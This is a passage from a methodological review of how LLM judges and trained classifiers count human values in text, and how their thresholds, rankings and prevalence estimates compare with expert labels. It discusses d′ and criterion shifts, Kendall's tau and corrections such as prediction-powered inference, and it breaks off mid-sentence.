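Measuring d′ and c before and after a change of prompt requires knowing the correct answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used a task unrelated to values for which they were known, judging whether a person or an AI wrote each of a set of German texts. It tested six small open-weight models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Some prompts stated what share of the texts came from an AI, and the order of the two answers varied. The table shows the average size of the shifts.

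| Change to the prompt | Shift in c | Shift in d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two answers reversed | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Any statement of the share added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The criterion shifted several times as much as discrimination did. In the most extreme case, OLMo 2 before post-training labeled 89% of short chat messages as AI-written when the answers were listed in one order, and none when they were listed in the other.

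The separation is not perfect, since changing the stated share produced a detectable shift in d′ in 28 of 72 comparisons. The averages also understate the effect on the criterion, because in 24 comparisons the model gave nearly every text the same answer, which left the criterion no room to move. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the criterion shifted detectably every time and d′ did so three times.

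A researcher coding a rare value might try to prevent false positives by telling the judge that only 3% of sentences express it. In a test where models judged whether texts were written by humans or AI, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should multiply an ideal observer's odds of answering "AI" by 16. On a logarithmic scale, the six models moved only 6–51% as far as they should have before post-training, but five of them moved 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as they should have afterward. Stating the share of human texts first, instead of the share of AI texts, nearly halved the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B. Stating a base rate can therefore make a lenient judge far too strict, and the size of the correction is hard to predict.

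Some of the models' errors came from interpreting evidence backward. Changing the threshold, or how much evidence a model requires, cannot fix these errors. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper texts, meaning it rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, although in that collection they were signs of human writing.

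### The FlipAct test

To compare thresholds between models, researchers need a common scale of evidence. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built one for a practical question, whether using a tool is wise in a given situation. Their test, FlipAct, gives each situation a number *v* for its distance from normal and each tool a number for the change it causes. The score is how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal:

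Δ*U* = |*v*| − |*v* + change|

A very dry room has *v* = −2. A humidifier that adds 2 scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the right answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 scores 2 − 5 = −3, so the right answer is no. In a dangerously wet room (*v* = 3), both answers flip, although the model needs the same knowledge of the tools. Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's answers:

probability of yes = σ(*a*(Δ*U* − τ))

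The slope *a* measures discrimination, and τ is the score at which the model becomes more likely to say yes than no. The correct value of τ is close to zero. Of 44 open models, 21 gave a reliable estimate of τ without extended reasoning, and 18 of those were too strict.

As with the flip pair, strictness could come from a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the tool should be used. A preference for "no" makes a model look strict on the original question and lenient on the reversed one. If τ is 2.5 on the original and −1.5 on the reversed question, the threshold for evidence is their average, 0.5, and the preference for "no" adds 2 to the first and subtracts 2 from the second. Among 16 models tested, this preference explained nearly all the strictness of three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B.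 The other twelve were still strict with the preference removed.

The results also cast doubt on the usual picture of a threshold, in which a strict judge rejects weak cases first and accepts strong ones. No model said yes reliably more often when a tool helped a great deal than when it helped a little, and the typical model said yes to only about half of the helpful actions at every level of improvement. This may be partly because a bigger improvement is not necessarily easier to recognize. But if value judges behave the same way, a strict judge could miss open appeals to security about as often as faint ones, and moving the cut-off would not recover the right texts. Scores from the judge would show whether this happens.

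Size does not determine how strict a model is. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B with the same number of parameters had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. A model's strictness on FlipAct also did not predict its strictness elsewhere. Across 18 models, the FlipAct criterion had a near-zero correlation with results on three other tests of when to act, and its positive correlation with results on a fourth depended on three models.

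Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together, and the FlipAct results support this. Dong and colleagues trained four models to act more readily, and the criterion moved in that direction in all 23 comparisons on other tests, with little change in discrimination. Training can thus shift a model's threshold on many tasks at once, but the threshold on any one task still depends on the question. It is therefore unsafe to use a criterion or severity measured with one codebook and answer format to correct counts made with another, even if the judge is the same.

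### Stricter codebooks and added examples

Becker and colleagues ran the closest experiment on moral values. Detailed instructions shifted the balance of errors in one direction and added examples shifted it in the other, as changes in threshold would. The instructions had the larger effect.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared how three people and 13 models classified the same texts before and after a codebook revision that added clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with people, and several reached 0.54–0.64, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. The revision changed definitions and boundaries together, so the gain could come from either, and the task was not value coding. Agreement with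 people also doesn't show whether the models converged with each other, because two models with equal scores may err on different texts.

Judges may not follow the definitions at all. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching definitions to the wrong labels, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that follows the codebook should then call a rally a march. Mistral-7B did so for only 11% of protest reports and kept the original label for 56%. On sentences from party platforms, with 49 categories, the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of the remaining answers matched neither label. Training the model on human-coded texts made it more likely to keep the original labels.

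This is a harsh test on small, older models, and a model that ignores an absurd definition might still follow a slightly narrower one. Still, the result suggests that models can apply the everyday meaning of a familiar name such as "security" even when the codebook defines it differently. Two judges given Wu and Piper's broad definition of security could disagree because only one of them used it.

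Examples affect the labels more, but a judge may not learn from them what a category means. When Mishra and colleagues added the most similar human-coded texts to the prompt, Mistral-7B's F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence and from 0.40 to 0.55 on party platforms. On these two tasks, copying the most common label among the added examples gave 74–93% of the improvement. When the researchers changed the labels on the examples, the model's answers changed too. Two judges given the same examples may therefore agree because they copy the same labels.

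Examples can also improve discrimination. In Laubrock's study, 16 labeled examples raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, while two examples hardly helped. Better agreement between two judges after a researcher adds examples therefore doesn't prove that they had differed only in threshold.

Models that share a codebook can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a Llama and a Gemma model coded reports of political violence with identical instructions and made many of their errors on the same documents. The paper suggests that these errors have a common source, which could be the codebook or the reference labels. Revising a prompt until two judges agree is risky for the same reason. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people repeatedly revised prompts without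 reference labels to check against. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the accuracy of the labels.

No study seems to have varied the strictness of a value codebook and measured whether several judges converge. A useful study would have each judge code the same texts under a loose rule (the text could evoke security) and a strict one (the text gives security as a reason for acting), once with yes and no as the answers and once with arbitrary letters. If a judge chooses the equivalent of yes more often with letters, the answer words were biasing its labels, which no codebook will fix. If a gap between two judges persists with letters but closes under the strict rule, they probably differed in how explicit an appeal had to be. A judge whose labels hardly change between the two rules is probably using the name of the value instead of the definition.

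## Ranking studies and when agreement on order is enough

When two judges give different counts, researchers often argue that the ranking is still the same. The strength of this argument depends on what the judges rank. A study of coded values contains three rankings that are easy to confuse: texts by how strongly they express a value, values by how often they occur, and systems by their scores.

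### Texts, values and systems

Suppose two AI systems each give ten answers, which appeal to security to different degrees.

| | Strong appeal | Faint appeal | No appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System X | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| System Y | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A strict judge counts only strong appeals to security, and a lenient judge counts faint ones too. Both order the 20 answers the same way by strength of appeal. But the strict judge counts three of X's answers and one of Y's, while the lenient judge counts four of X's and six of Y's. The ranking of the two systems reverses, although the judges differ only in threshold.

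If both judges also find power in one answer from each system, they agree that security is more common than power, by 4 to 2 for the strict judge and 10 to 2 for the lenient one. So agreement on the order of values doesn't guarantee agreement on the order of systems either. Conversely, a third judge might mark three of X's answers and one of Y's, all from the answers with no appeal. It would rank the systems as the strict judge does without marking any of the same answers.

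The systems switch ranks when the threshold moves because X makes a few open appeals and Y makes many faint ones. If the evidence had the same bell-shaped spread in both systems' answers, moving the threshold would raise or lower both shares without changing their order.

### Why correlations across values are high

Agreement on the order of values is weak evidence that judges read texts alike, because almost any judge will find security more often than power in a collection of stories or advice. Wu and Piper report a rank correlation of 0.867 between their two judges, but their published frequencies show that it depends little on which texts the judges label. The judges' frequencies for the human morals correlate at 0.94. Replacing Gemini's frequencies for those morals with its frequencies for the morals GPT-4o wrote, so that the two judges are labeling different texts, gives a correlation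 of 0.96. The judges therefore did not need to agree about any particular moral to produce a high correlation, though it helps that all the morals concern the same 14 stories.

A judge that ignored the texts and labeled at random, at the usual rate for each value, would also put the values in nearly the right order. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing judges one value at a time, for example by checking whether they rank the same texts or groups of texts high on security. They can also correlate the differences between groups instead of the raw frequencies, which gave lower correlations for the story morals.

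### When order is enough

Some tasks only require ranking texts. A researcher who wants the 50 posts that most clearly express humility can take the 50 with the highest scores, and it doesn't matter whether the judge would label 60 posts humble or 600. But the judge has to give scores, because yes-or-no labels don't rank the texts within the yes group.

Ranking systems requires a further condition, which follows from the formula for a judge's share of yes answers. If the judge has the same true positive rate *H* and false positive rate *F* on both systems' texts, then

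difference in the judge's shares = difference in prevalence × (*H* − *F*)

If *H* and *F* are the same for both systems and *H* is larger than *F*, the judge reports a higher share for the system that expresses the value more often. Suppose the true prevalences are 30% and 25%, with *H* at 0.80 and *F* at 0.20. The judge reports 38% and 35%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three but the order is still correct. If the false positive rate is instead 0.25 on the second system's texts, the judge reports 38% and 39%, and the order is wrong.

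*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) provides an example of both cases by ranking search systems using labels for how relevant their results are. A classifier that graded too generously raised every system's score but ranked the systems only somewhat less accurately than a better source of labels did. Labels based on BM25, a formula that matches keywords, produced a ranking that correlated negatively with the official one. They gave the highest grades to the passages that keyword-based systems tend to retrieve, so their errors favored those systems.

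### Pass marks, gaps and trends

A stable ranking of systems does not establish their absolute scores. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI systems solve 15 German law cases. Six judges graded the same solutions out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The last column of the table gives the difference between the average grades of two systems, Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 4.

| Judge | Rank correlation with GPT-5.4-mini | Solutions passed | Gap between Opus 4.7 and Llama 4 |
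| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 62% | 32 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 58% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 59% | 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 71% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 74% | 45 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.92 | 88% | 30 points |

All six judges rank the systems in much the same order, but the share of answers they pass ranges from 58% to 88%, and the gap between the same two systems is 50% larger under some judges than under others. A researcher who used GPT-5.4-mini one year and Qwen the next would see the pass rate rise by 26 points even if the systems had submitted identical answers. To measure a trend after changing judges, the researcher would have to regrade the old answers with the new judge.

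Subtracting each judge's average leniency helps only partly. Nagl and colleagues estimated that leniency by comparing the judges with human graders on a smaller set of solutions. After the correction, pass rates still ranged from 46% to 62%, and Gemini went from the second most lenient judge to the strictest.

Gemini was also more lenient with AI-written solutions than with human-written ones. It scored the AI-written solutions about 18 points higher than the human graders did, and the human-written ones about 7 points higher. These averages come from only 15 AI-written and 30 human-written solutions. If they are roughly right, Gemini could rank AI systems well against each other and still favor them over people by about 11 points.

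### A preregistered test against human votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether rankings of systems still hold when judges often disagree with people about individual answers. They used 4,000 comparisons of answers from nine systems from 2025, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their own request and vote for the better one. Five judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order.

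They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Before collecting the judges' results, they predicted a median kappa below 0.6 for individual verdicts and a median tau above 0.8 for the rankings. For the 23 pairs of systems on which the voters had a clear preference, the table's last column shows how many the judge also had a clear preference on, and how often that preference matched the voters'.

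| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Clear preferences that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted. It is low partly because Han and Kim left out votes for a tie, which makes every tie from a judge count as a disagreement. The median tau was only 0.67, so the prediction that rankings would hold up was wrong. A tau of 0.89 means two of the 36 pairs of systems are in the wrong order. At 0.67 there are six such pairs, and at 0.17 there are 15, which is hardly better than a random order. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

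Researchers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tried this with the three cheaper judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. Requiring two of them to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 0.80 to 0.90, but only because it filtered out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were right about the same 22 pairs and wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other added nothing. Pairing either with Luna left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of those were right. A researcher without human labels could not tell which of these situations applied.

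Collecting more verdicts from a poorly aligned judge did not help much either. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna's verdicts did not settle on the voters' preference for 16 of the 23 pairs, and Opus's did not for eight. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts per pair were enough for all but one pair.

The rankings alone could not show whether a judge's disagreements with voters were random or reflected a consistent preference, because tau is too coarse with only nine systems. Han and Kim simulated judges that agreed with the voters as often as the real ones did but disagreed at random. Every real judge's tau was within the range these simulations produced.

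Breaking the verdicts down by developer showed consistent preferences, including some for a judge's own family of models. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems 0.25 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Voters had ranked the three Anthropic systems last, so this preference was bound to change the order. Haiku and Flash-Lite scored Anthropic's systems lower than voters did and scored Google's and OpenAI's, which held the top four places, higher. They therefore widened the gaps between systems while keeping nearly the same order, as expected of judges that share the voters' preferences but apply them more consistently than individual voters do.

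The votes recorded which answer people preferred, not which values it expressed. A judge could recognize appeals to security well and still prefer different answers from Arena users. Each comparison also had only one voter, and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The study is a good reason not to assume that rankings are stable, but it is weaker evidence of how value judges would rank systems.

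### How averages can agree when single labels do not

Haiku can have a kappa of only 0.27 and a tau of 0.89 because a system's score averages many verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel out. Contreras (2026) measured this effect in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. People and a panel of three LLM judges rated the same 300 answers from 25 models on five traits, such as guardedness and deference. On single answers, the correlation between human and LLM ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model raised these correlations to 0.38 and 0.78.

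A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that differences between models make up 10% of the variation in both people's and a judge's ratings, and that the other 90% is unrelated noise. Their ratings of single answers would correlate at 0.10. Averaging 12 answers per model, the average number in Contreras's comparison, divides the noise by 12 and raises the correlation to

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 12) = 0.57

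The published correlations are probably somewhat high, because Contreras chose the 300 answers to cover the full range of the judges' scores. When the judges' scores were averaged over all 2,500 answers in the study, their correlations with the human averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.63.

Averaging does not remove an error that affects all of a model's answers. One of the five traits was verbosity, defined as unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. The judges' average verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the length of the models' answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If the judges' ratings partly reflected length rather than unrequested material, models that give long answers would rank too high on verbosity, however many answers were averaged.

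How well a judge recovers the human ranking also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that each agreed with people on the winner in 60% of comparisons. The judges whose mistakes fell mostly on close pairs recovered the human ranking much better than those whose mistakes fell on pairs that were far apart. Putting a very weak text above a very strong one changes a ranking far more than swapping two neighbors does.

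Brocai and Becker found something similar using real language models as judges to rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict regardless of which text came first for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69, because Gemma was undecided mostly about close pairs.

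Mistakes on close pairs are tolerable when a study ranks texts but not when it counts how many express a value, because borderline texts that hardly affect a ranking can considerably change the estimated prevalence.

### Why some judges rank systems almost identically

The judges in *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) agreed far more closely than those in Han and Kim's study. Four judges (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) marked 23 AI systems on 74 questions from examinations for Brazilian magistrates. Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all judges give the same ranking, was 0.984. Tau between any two judges was 0.90–0.95. They still differed in leniency, since Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 of the 23 systems a higher score than any other judge did.

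The systems' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, a spread so wide that almost any competent judge would put most of them in the right order. In the published scores, the systems ranked ninth to seventeenth have averages between 3.84 and 4.41. Among these nine, tau between pairs of judges falls to between 0.31 and 0.70, with an average of 0.51. The near-perfect agreement across all the systems is therefore weak evidence that the judges could rank similar systems, which a comparison of leading chatbots usually requires.

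*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It compares an LLM judge with human experts on hypotheses that AI systems proposed in six fields. The overall tau was 0.90, but it was 0.97 for financial analysis, where the systems' ratings were most spread out, and 0.53 for biomedical science, where they were least spread out. Two fields are too few to establish the cause, and Zhong and colleagues attribute the low biomedical figure to "interdisciplinary noise".

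The Brazilian judges also had official marking schemes that listed the points an answer should contain. When GPT-5.2 used those schemes to write answers, all four judges gave those answers nearly full marks. The Arena judges only had to decide which answer better served the user, which leaves more room for taste.

Pires and colleagues had no human scores and compared judges only with one another, while Han and Kim compared judges with people. Judges can agree because they share a bias. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that, when scoring legal reasoning, three judges agreed with one another far more than human annotators did. The judges and the people ranked the three settings identically, but three settings allow only six possible orders.

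Agreement also depends on which people supply the reference ratings. Narayanan (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the ratings of three experts but only at 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd workers' average ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the gap. Opus and Sonnet's low agreement with Arena voters may also reflect different standards rather than poor judgment.

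A ranking can depend on the form of the question as much as on the judge. When Zhong and colleagues replaced head-to-head comparisons with scores from 1 to 5, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at a tau of only 0.52–0.82, depending on the field. In the scientific fields, at least 95% of the scores were 4 or higher, so they barely separated the systems. A judge that marks a value as present in nearly every answer has the same problem, and a stricter threshold or a finer scale would separate the systems better.

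## Value counts checked against expert labels

A judge can rank systems correctly but still misreport the share of each system's texts that express a value, and detecting that error requires reference labels. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) counted the nineteen refined Schwartz values in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos and compared the counts with experts' labels. The documents were originally in nine languages, and those not in English were machine-translated.

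Yeste and Rosso mainly used a trained classifier rather than a prompted LLM. It averages the probabilities from three DeBERTa-based models trained on 44,758 other sentences with expert labels. Because the classifier returns a probability for each value in each sentence, they could move the threshold and see how the counts changed. They chose thresholds and fitted corrections on a separate validation set, also labeled by the experts.

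### Three thresholds for one classifier

The default rule labels a value as present when its probability is at least 0.5. Under this rule, the classifier found 39% fewer value mentions than the experts did, where a mention is one value in one sentence.

Researchers in this field usually tune the threshold to maximize macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate values. The tuned threshold gave 28% too many mentions. F1 doesn't count sentences correctly left unlabeled, so labeling generously improves the score for a rare value. The tuned threshold lay between 0.23 and 0.29, and only 18–20% of the validation sentences with probabilities in that range contained the value.

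The third rule matches prevalence. If the experts marked a value in 3% of the validation sentences, the researcher sets the threshold so that the classifier also marks it in 3% of them. The validation set then has as many false positives as missed sentences. On the test sentences, this rule brought the total within 1% of the experts' total. Macro-F1, the usual accuracy score, was 0.336, compared with 0.335 for the tuned threshold, even though the tuned threshold's count was off by 28%. Both scores are low, so many individual labels were wrong even when the total was nearly right.

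Matching works only if the new texts resemble the labeled ones. Here the two sets were so similar that the classifier was hardly needed. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.21 percentage points per value, compared with 0.27 for reusing the experts' validation percentages. For single languages, the matched thresholds missed the total by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

### Why differences between groups shrink

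A classifier can get the total count right and still get the differences between groups wrong. In an example from Yeste and Rosso, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and a classifier finds half of the sentences that carry it and wrongly marks 5% of the others. It would therefore mark 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences, reducing the difference from 8 percentage points to 3.6.

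| | Manifestos | News | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True share | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Correct labels | 7% | 3% | 4 points |
| False labels | 4.3% | 4.7% | −0.4 points |
| Measured share | 11.3% | 7.7% | 3.6 points |

The average of the two measured shares is 9.5%, close to the true 10%, but the difference has shrunk by more than half. The cause is the factor *H* − *F*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which also shrank the gaps between AI systems. With π for prevalence, the formula for the measured share can be rewritten as

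*F* + π(*H* − *F*)

If *H* and *F* are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's cancels the first *F* and leaves the true contrast multiplied by *H* − *F*. In the example, a true contrast of 8 becomes 0.45 × 8 = 3.6. The errors shrink the contrast because false positives can occur only where the value is absent, so the group that expresses the value less often gets more of them.

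How much the measured contrast shrinks depends on the classifier's threshold as well as its discrimination. The classifier in the example has a d′ of 1.64 and a strict criterion of 0.82. With the same d′ and a criterion of zero, it would find 79% of the sentences that contain the value and wrongly mark 21% of the others. The measured contrast would rise from 3.6 to 4.7 points, but the classifier would mark 26% of all sentences, although only 10% contain the value. Two classifiers that discriminate equally well can therefore produce contrasts of different sizes, and the one with the more accurate contrast may have the less accurate total.

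Other kinds of classification have the same problem. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which studies language models that infer people's demographic group from their names, describes how misclassification shrinks group differences toward zero. It adds that the bias can go in either direction when there are more than two groups and a model labels only some of the names. Refusals could also bias value counts. If a judge refuses to code the angriest texts and the researcher records each refusal as "no value", the group that wrote more of those texts will seem to express fewer values.

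### Averaged probabilities and adjusted counts

Yeste and Rosso tested several remedies on two kinds of contrast. The 19 genre contrasts compare manifestos with news on each value, and nine show a statistically significant difference in the experts' labels. The 684 language contrasts compare every pair of the nine languages on each value, and 126 are significant. In the table, a size of 1 means the estimated differences are on average as large as the experts'.

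| Method | Total mentions (experts = 1) | Size of genre differences | Size of language differences | Significant language differences found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count, default threshold | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 42% |
| Count, tuned for macro-F1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 52% |
| Count, matched to prevalence | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 58% |
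| Adjusted count | 1.04 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 37% |
| Division by measured shrinkage | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Correction with each group's own labels | 1.00 | – | – | 86% |

One remedy is to average the probabilities over each group instead of applying a threshold. The researcher first calibrates them on the validation set, so that about 30% of the sentences with a probability of 0.3 carry the value. The total was exact, but the differences between groups shrank more than under prevalence-matched counting. About 90% of the validation sentences came from news, and the same calibration applied to every sentence. If manifestos express a value more often for reasons the classifier doesn't pick up from single sentences, their average stays too low.

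Averaging also produced false findings. Of the 13 genre differences that were significant with averaging, five were not significant in the experts' labels. The significance test accounted for random variation in which documents were sampled but not for systematic classifier error, so the margins of error were narrow even though the estimates were wrong.

Adjusted counts reverse the formula for the measured share:

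estimated prevalence = (measured share − *F*) ÷ (*H* − *F*)

In the example, (11.3% − 5%) ÷ 0.45 gives back 14%, and (7.7% − 5%) ÷ 0.45 gives back 6%. On the real texts, this method and two variants of it inflated the differences between genres by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. The methods assume that the classifier's error rates are the same in every group, but they differed between genres. For universalism-concern, one of the narrower values within universalism, the classifier found 55% of the manifesto sentences with the value and 41% of the news sentences with it. It also wrongly marked 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without the value and 2.8% of the news sentences without it.

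With those rates, the classifier in the invented example would mark 14.7% of manifesto sentences and 5.1% of news sentences. The gap of 9.6 points is slightly above the true 8 because the extra false positives in manifestos more than offset the usual shrinkage. A researcher who measured the error rates on both genres together, with nine news sentences for every manifesto sentence, would get an *H* of 44% and an *F* of 3.3%. Adjusting with these pooled rates would inflate the gap to 23.6 points, almost three times the true gap.

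The same offsetting errors explain why prevalence-matched counts kept genre differences at nearly their full size. The more a value was concentrated in manifestos, the more often the classifier tended to mark it there by mistake. Errors may not cancel as closely in another corpus, and differences between languages shrank by about 40% under the same thresholds.

Measuring *H* and *F* separately in each group removed the false assumption, and the estimated genre differences were then the right size on average. But each language had only 951 to 2,326 validation sentences, too few to estimate the error rates for rare values precisely. The estimates were so noisy that none of the nine previously significant genre differences remained significant.

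### Measured shrinkage and prediction-powered inference

Another remedy is to measure the shrinkage directly. The researcher finds the ratio of the classifier's contrasts to the experts' contrasts on the validation set, then divides the contrasts in the new texts by that ratio. If validation contrasts are 0.45 of their true size, a measured 3.6 points becomes 8. This correction raised the average size of the language differences from 0.58 to 0.90. For the significant differences, it reduced the average error from 2.25 to 1.83 points. Across all 684 contrasts, however, the average error rose from 1.29 to 1.54 points, because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies noise along with real differences.

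The ratio has to come from the same kind of comparison it is used to correct. When Yeste and Rosso divided genre differences by the shrinkage they had measured for languages, the corrected differences were 48% too large on average. Even a correction learned from eight languages did not always work for the ninth. The corrected differences involving French were about half as large as they should have been, while those involving Hebrew were more than one and a half times too large.

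The most accurate estimates used expert labels from every group. Prediction-powered inference takes the classifier's estimate for all the new texts in a group and adds its average error on the group's labeled texts:

corrected share = classifier's share in the new texts + (experts' share − classifier's share) in the labeled texts

Suppose the classifier finds tradition in 8% of new Greek sentences. In the labeled Greek documents, the experts found it in 7% of sentences and the classifier in 5%. Adding that 2-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 10%. The correction requires only the difference between the expert and classifier counts for that group, not how often the classifier missed tradition or marked it wrongly.

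Starting from calibrated probabilities, this method found 86% of the significant language differences, compared with 49% for prevalence-matched counts. Its average error over all language contrasts was 0.94 points. The experts' labels alone found 74% of the significant differences, with an average error of 1.34 points, so both the labels and the classifier contributed. The correction did not improve the results for genre, where plain counts were already accurate.

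Those results used about 58 labeled documents per language. With about 22, the method found 60% of the significant differences, compared with 51% for counts, and both had about the same average error over all contrasts. With about six, the method did worse than counts. A researcher with so few labels can still divide by the measured shrinkage, which stayed near 0.6 even when Yeste and Rosso used 25 documents in total.

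### Gemma-2-9B as a counter

Yeste and Rosso also tested LLM labels, but only from small open models that fit on an inexpensive graphics card. Google's Gemma-2-9B, released in 2024, did best on the validation set. When prompted with labeled examples, it marked 86% more value mentions than the experts did. Adding a first step that checked whether a sentence expressed any value at all reduced the excess to 61%. After training on the experts' labels, the same model marked 54% fewer mentions than the experts. A model that gives the most likely answer for a rare value will usually answer no, which may explain the undercount after training. The trained classifier had a similar problem at the default threshold.

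Leniency alone does not explain Gemma's errors. The experts found stimulation in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. Gemma, prompted with examples and using the first step, found it in 1.7% of manifesto sentences and 4.9% of news sentences. A uniform change of threshold would not normally reverse the contrast. Perhaps Gemma treated dramatic events in the news as stimulation, while the experts looked for an appeal to novelty or change. The reversal also appeared without the first step and in the validation set, but it comes from one run with one choice of examples.

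These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Larger models are not necessarily better at this task. In Yeste and Rosso's other study of this corpus, models with 12 to 123 billion parameters, prompted without examples, did not beat a small trained classifier, though that study scored individual labels, not counts.

### Thresholds among the experts

A separate team of experts coded each language. The teams marked a value in 30% of the French and English sentences and 86% of the Hebrew ones. If the texts expressed values equally often, the teams' thresholds would differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. The same calculation for Wu and Piper's judges, based on how often each found at least one value in the human story morals, gives about 1.3. Trained people may therefore differ in leniency as much as two language models do.

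The texts probably account for part of the gap. In *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), the head of each language team picked articles that seemed likely to express values. The Hebrew team discarded many articles as off topic and drew several hundred more, so its selection may have expressed values unusually often. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest that the rates may differ because of media coverage, conventions of public debate and the annotators' sensitivity.

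All 66 annotators had the same training and guidelines, and the team heads met weekly to settle difficult cases. Agreement before expert review was still moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486 overall, 0.340 for German and 0.680 for Greek. The calculation compares two annotators' marked passages when they share at least half their words. A passage that only one annotator marked apparently doesn't count, so alpha reflects how annotators interpreted passages more than how readily they marked them.

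Some of the disagreement was clearly about interpretation. Two annotators marked a passage about easing test rules so that there would be enough qualified drivers to take children to school. One labeled it universalism-concern and the other societal security. Neither would have chosen the other's label just by changing a threshold.

All the annotators also coded the same political speech as practice. Comparing how much of it each team marked would help separate differences in threshold from differences in the texts.

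The teams' habits affect how to read the 86% result, because prediction-powered inference moves each group's estimate toward that group's own experts. If the Hebrew team was lenient and the French team strict, the correction will restore that difference along with any real difference between Hebrew and French texts. Plain counts from one classifier trained on all the teams' labels might be closer to the truth for some contrasts. Yeste and Rosso repeated the comparison using each value's share of all value mentions, which removes the effect of a team's overall leniency, and reached the same conclusions. Using shares does not remove the effect of a habit that applies to only one value, such as a team's readiness to mark security.

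The reviewers of the labels also lowered some counts on purpose by keeping mainly the dominant value in each sentence. Some of the classifier's "false" labels may therefore be secondary values the reviewers had dropped.

### Corrections for LLM judges

Several 2026 papers apply the same corrections to LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares adjusted counts with prediction-powered inference on votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged answers from Claude Opus 4 against those from three other models. The researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as known and used them to estimate how often people preferred Claude.

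They used a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which gives the judge a weight λ:

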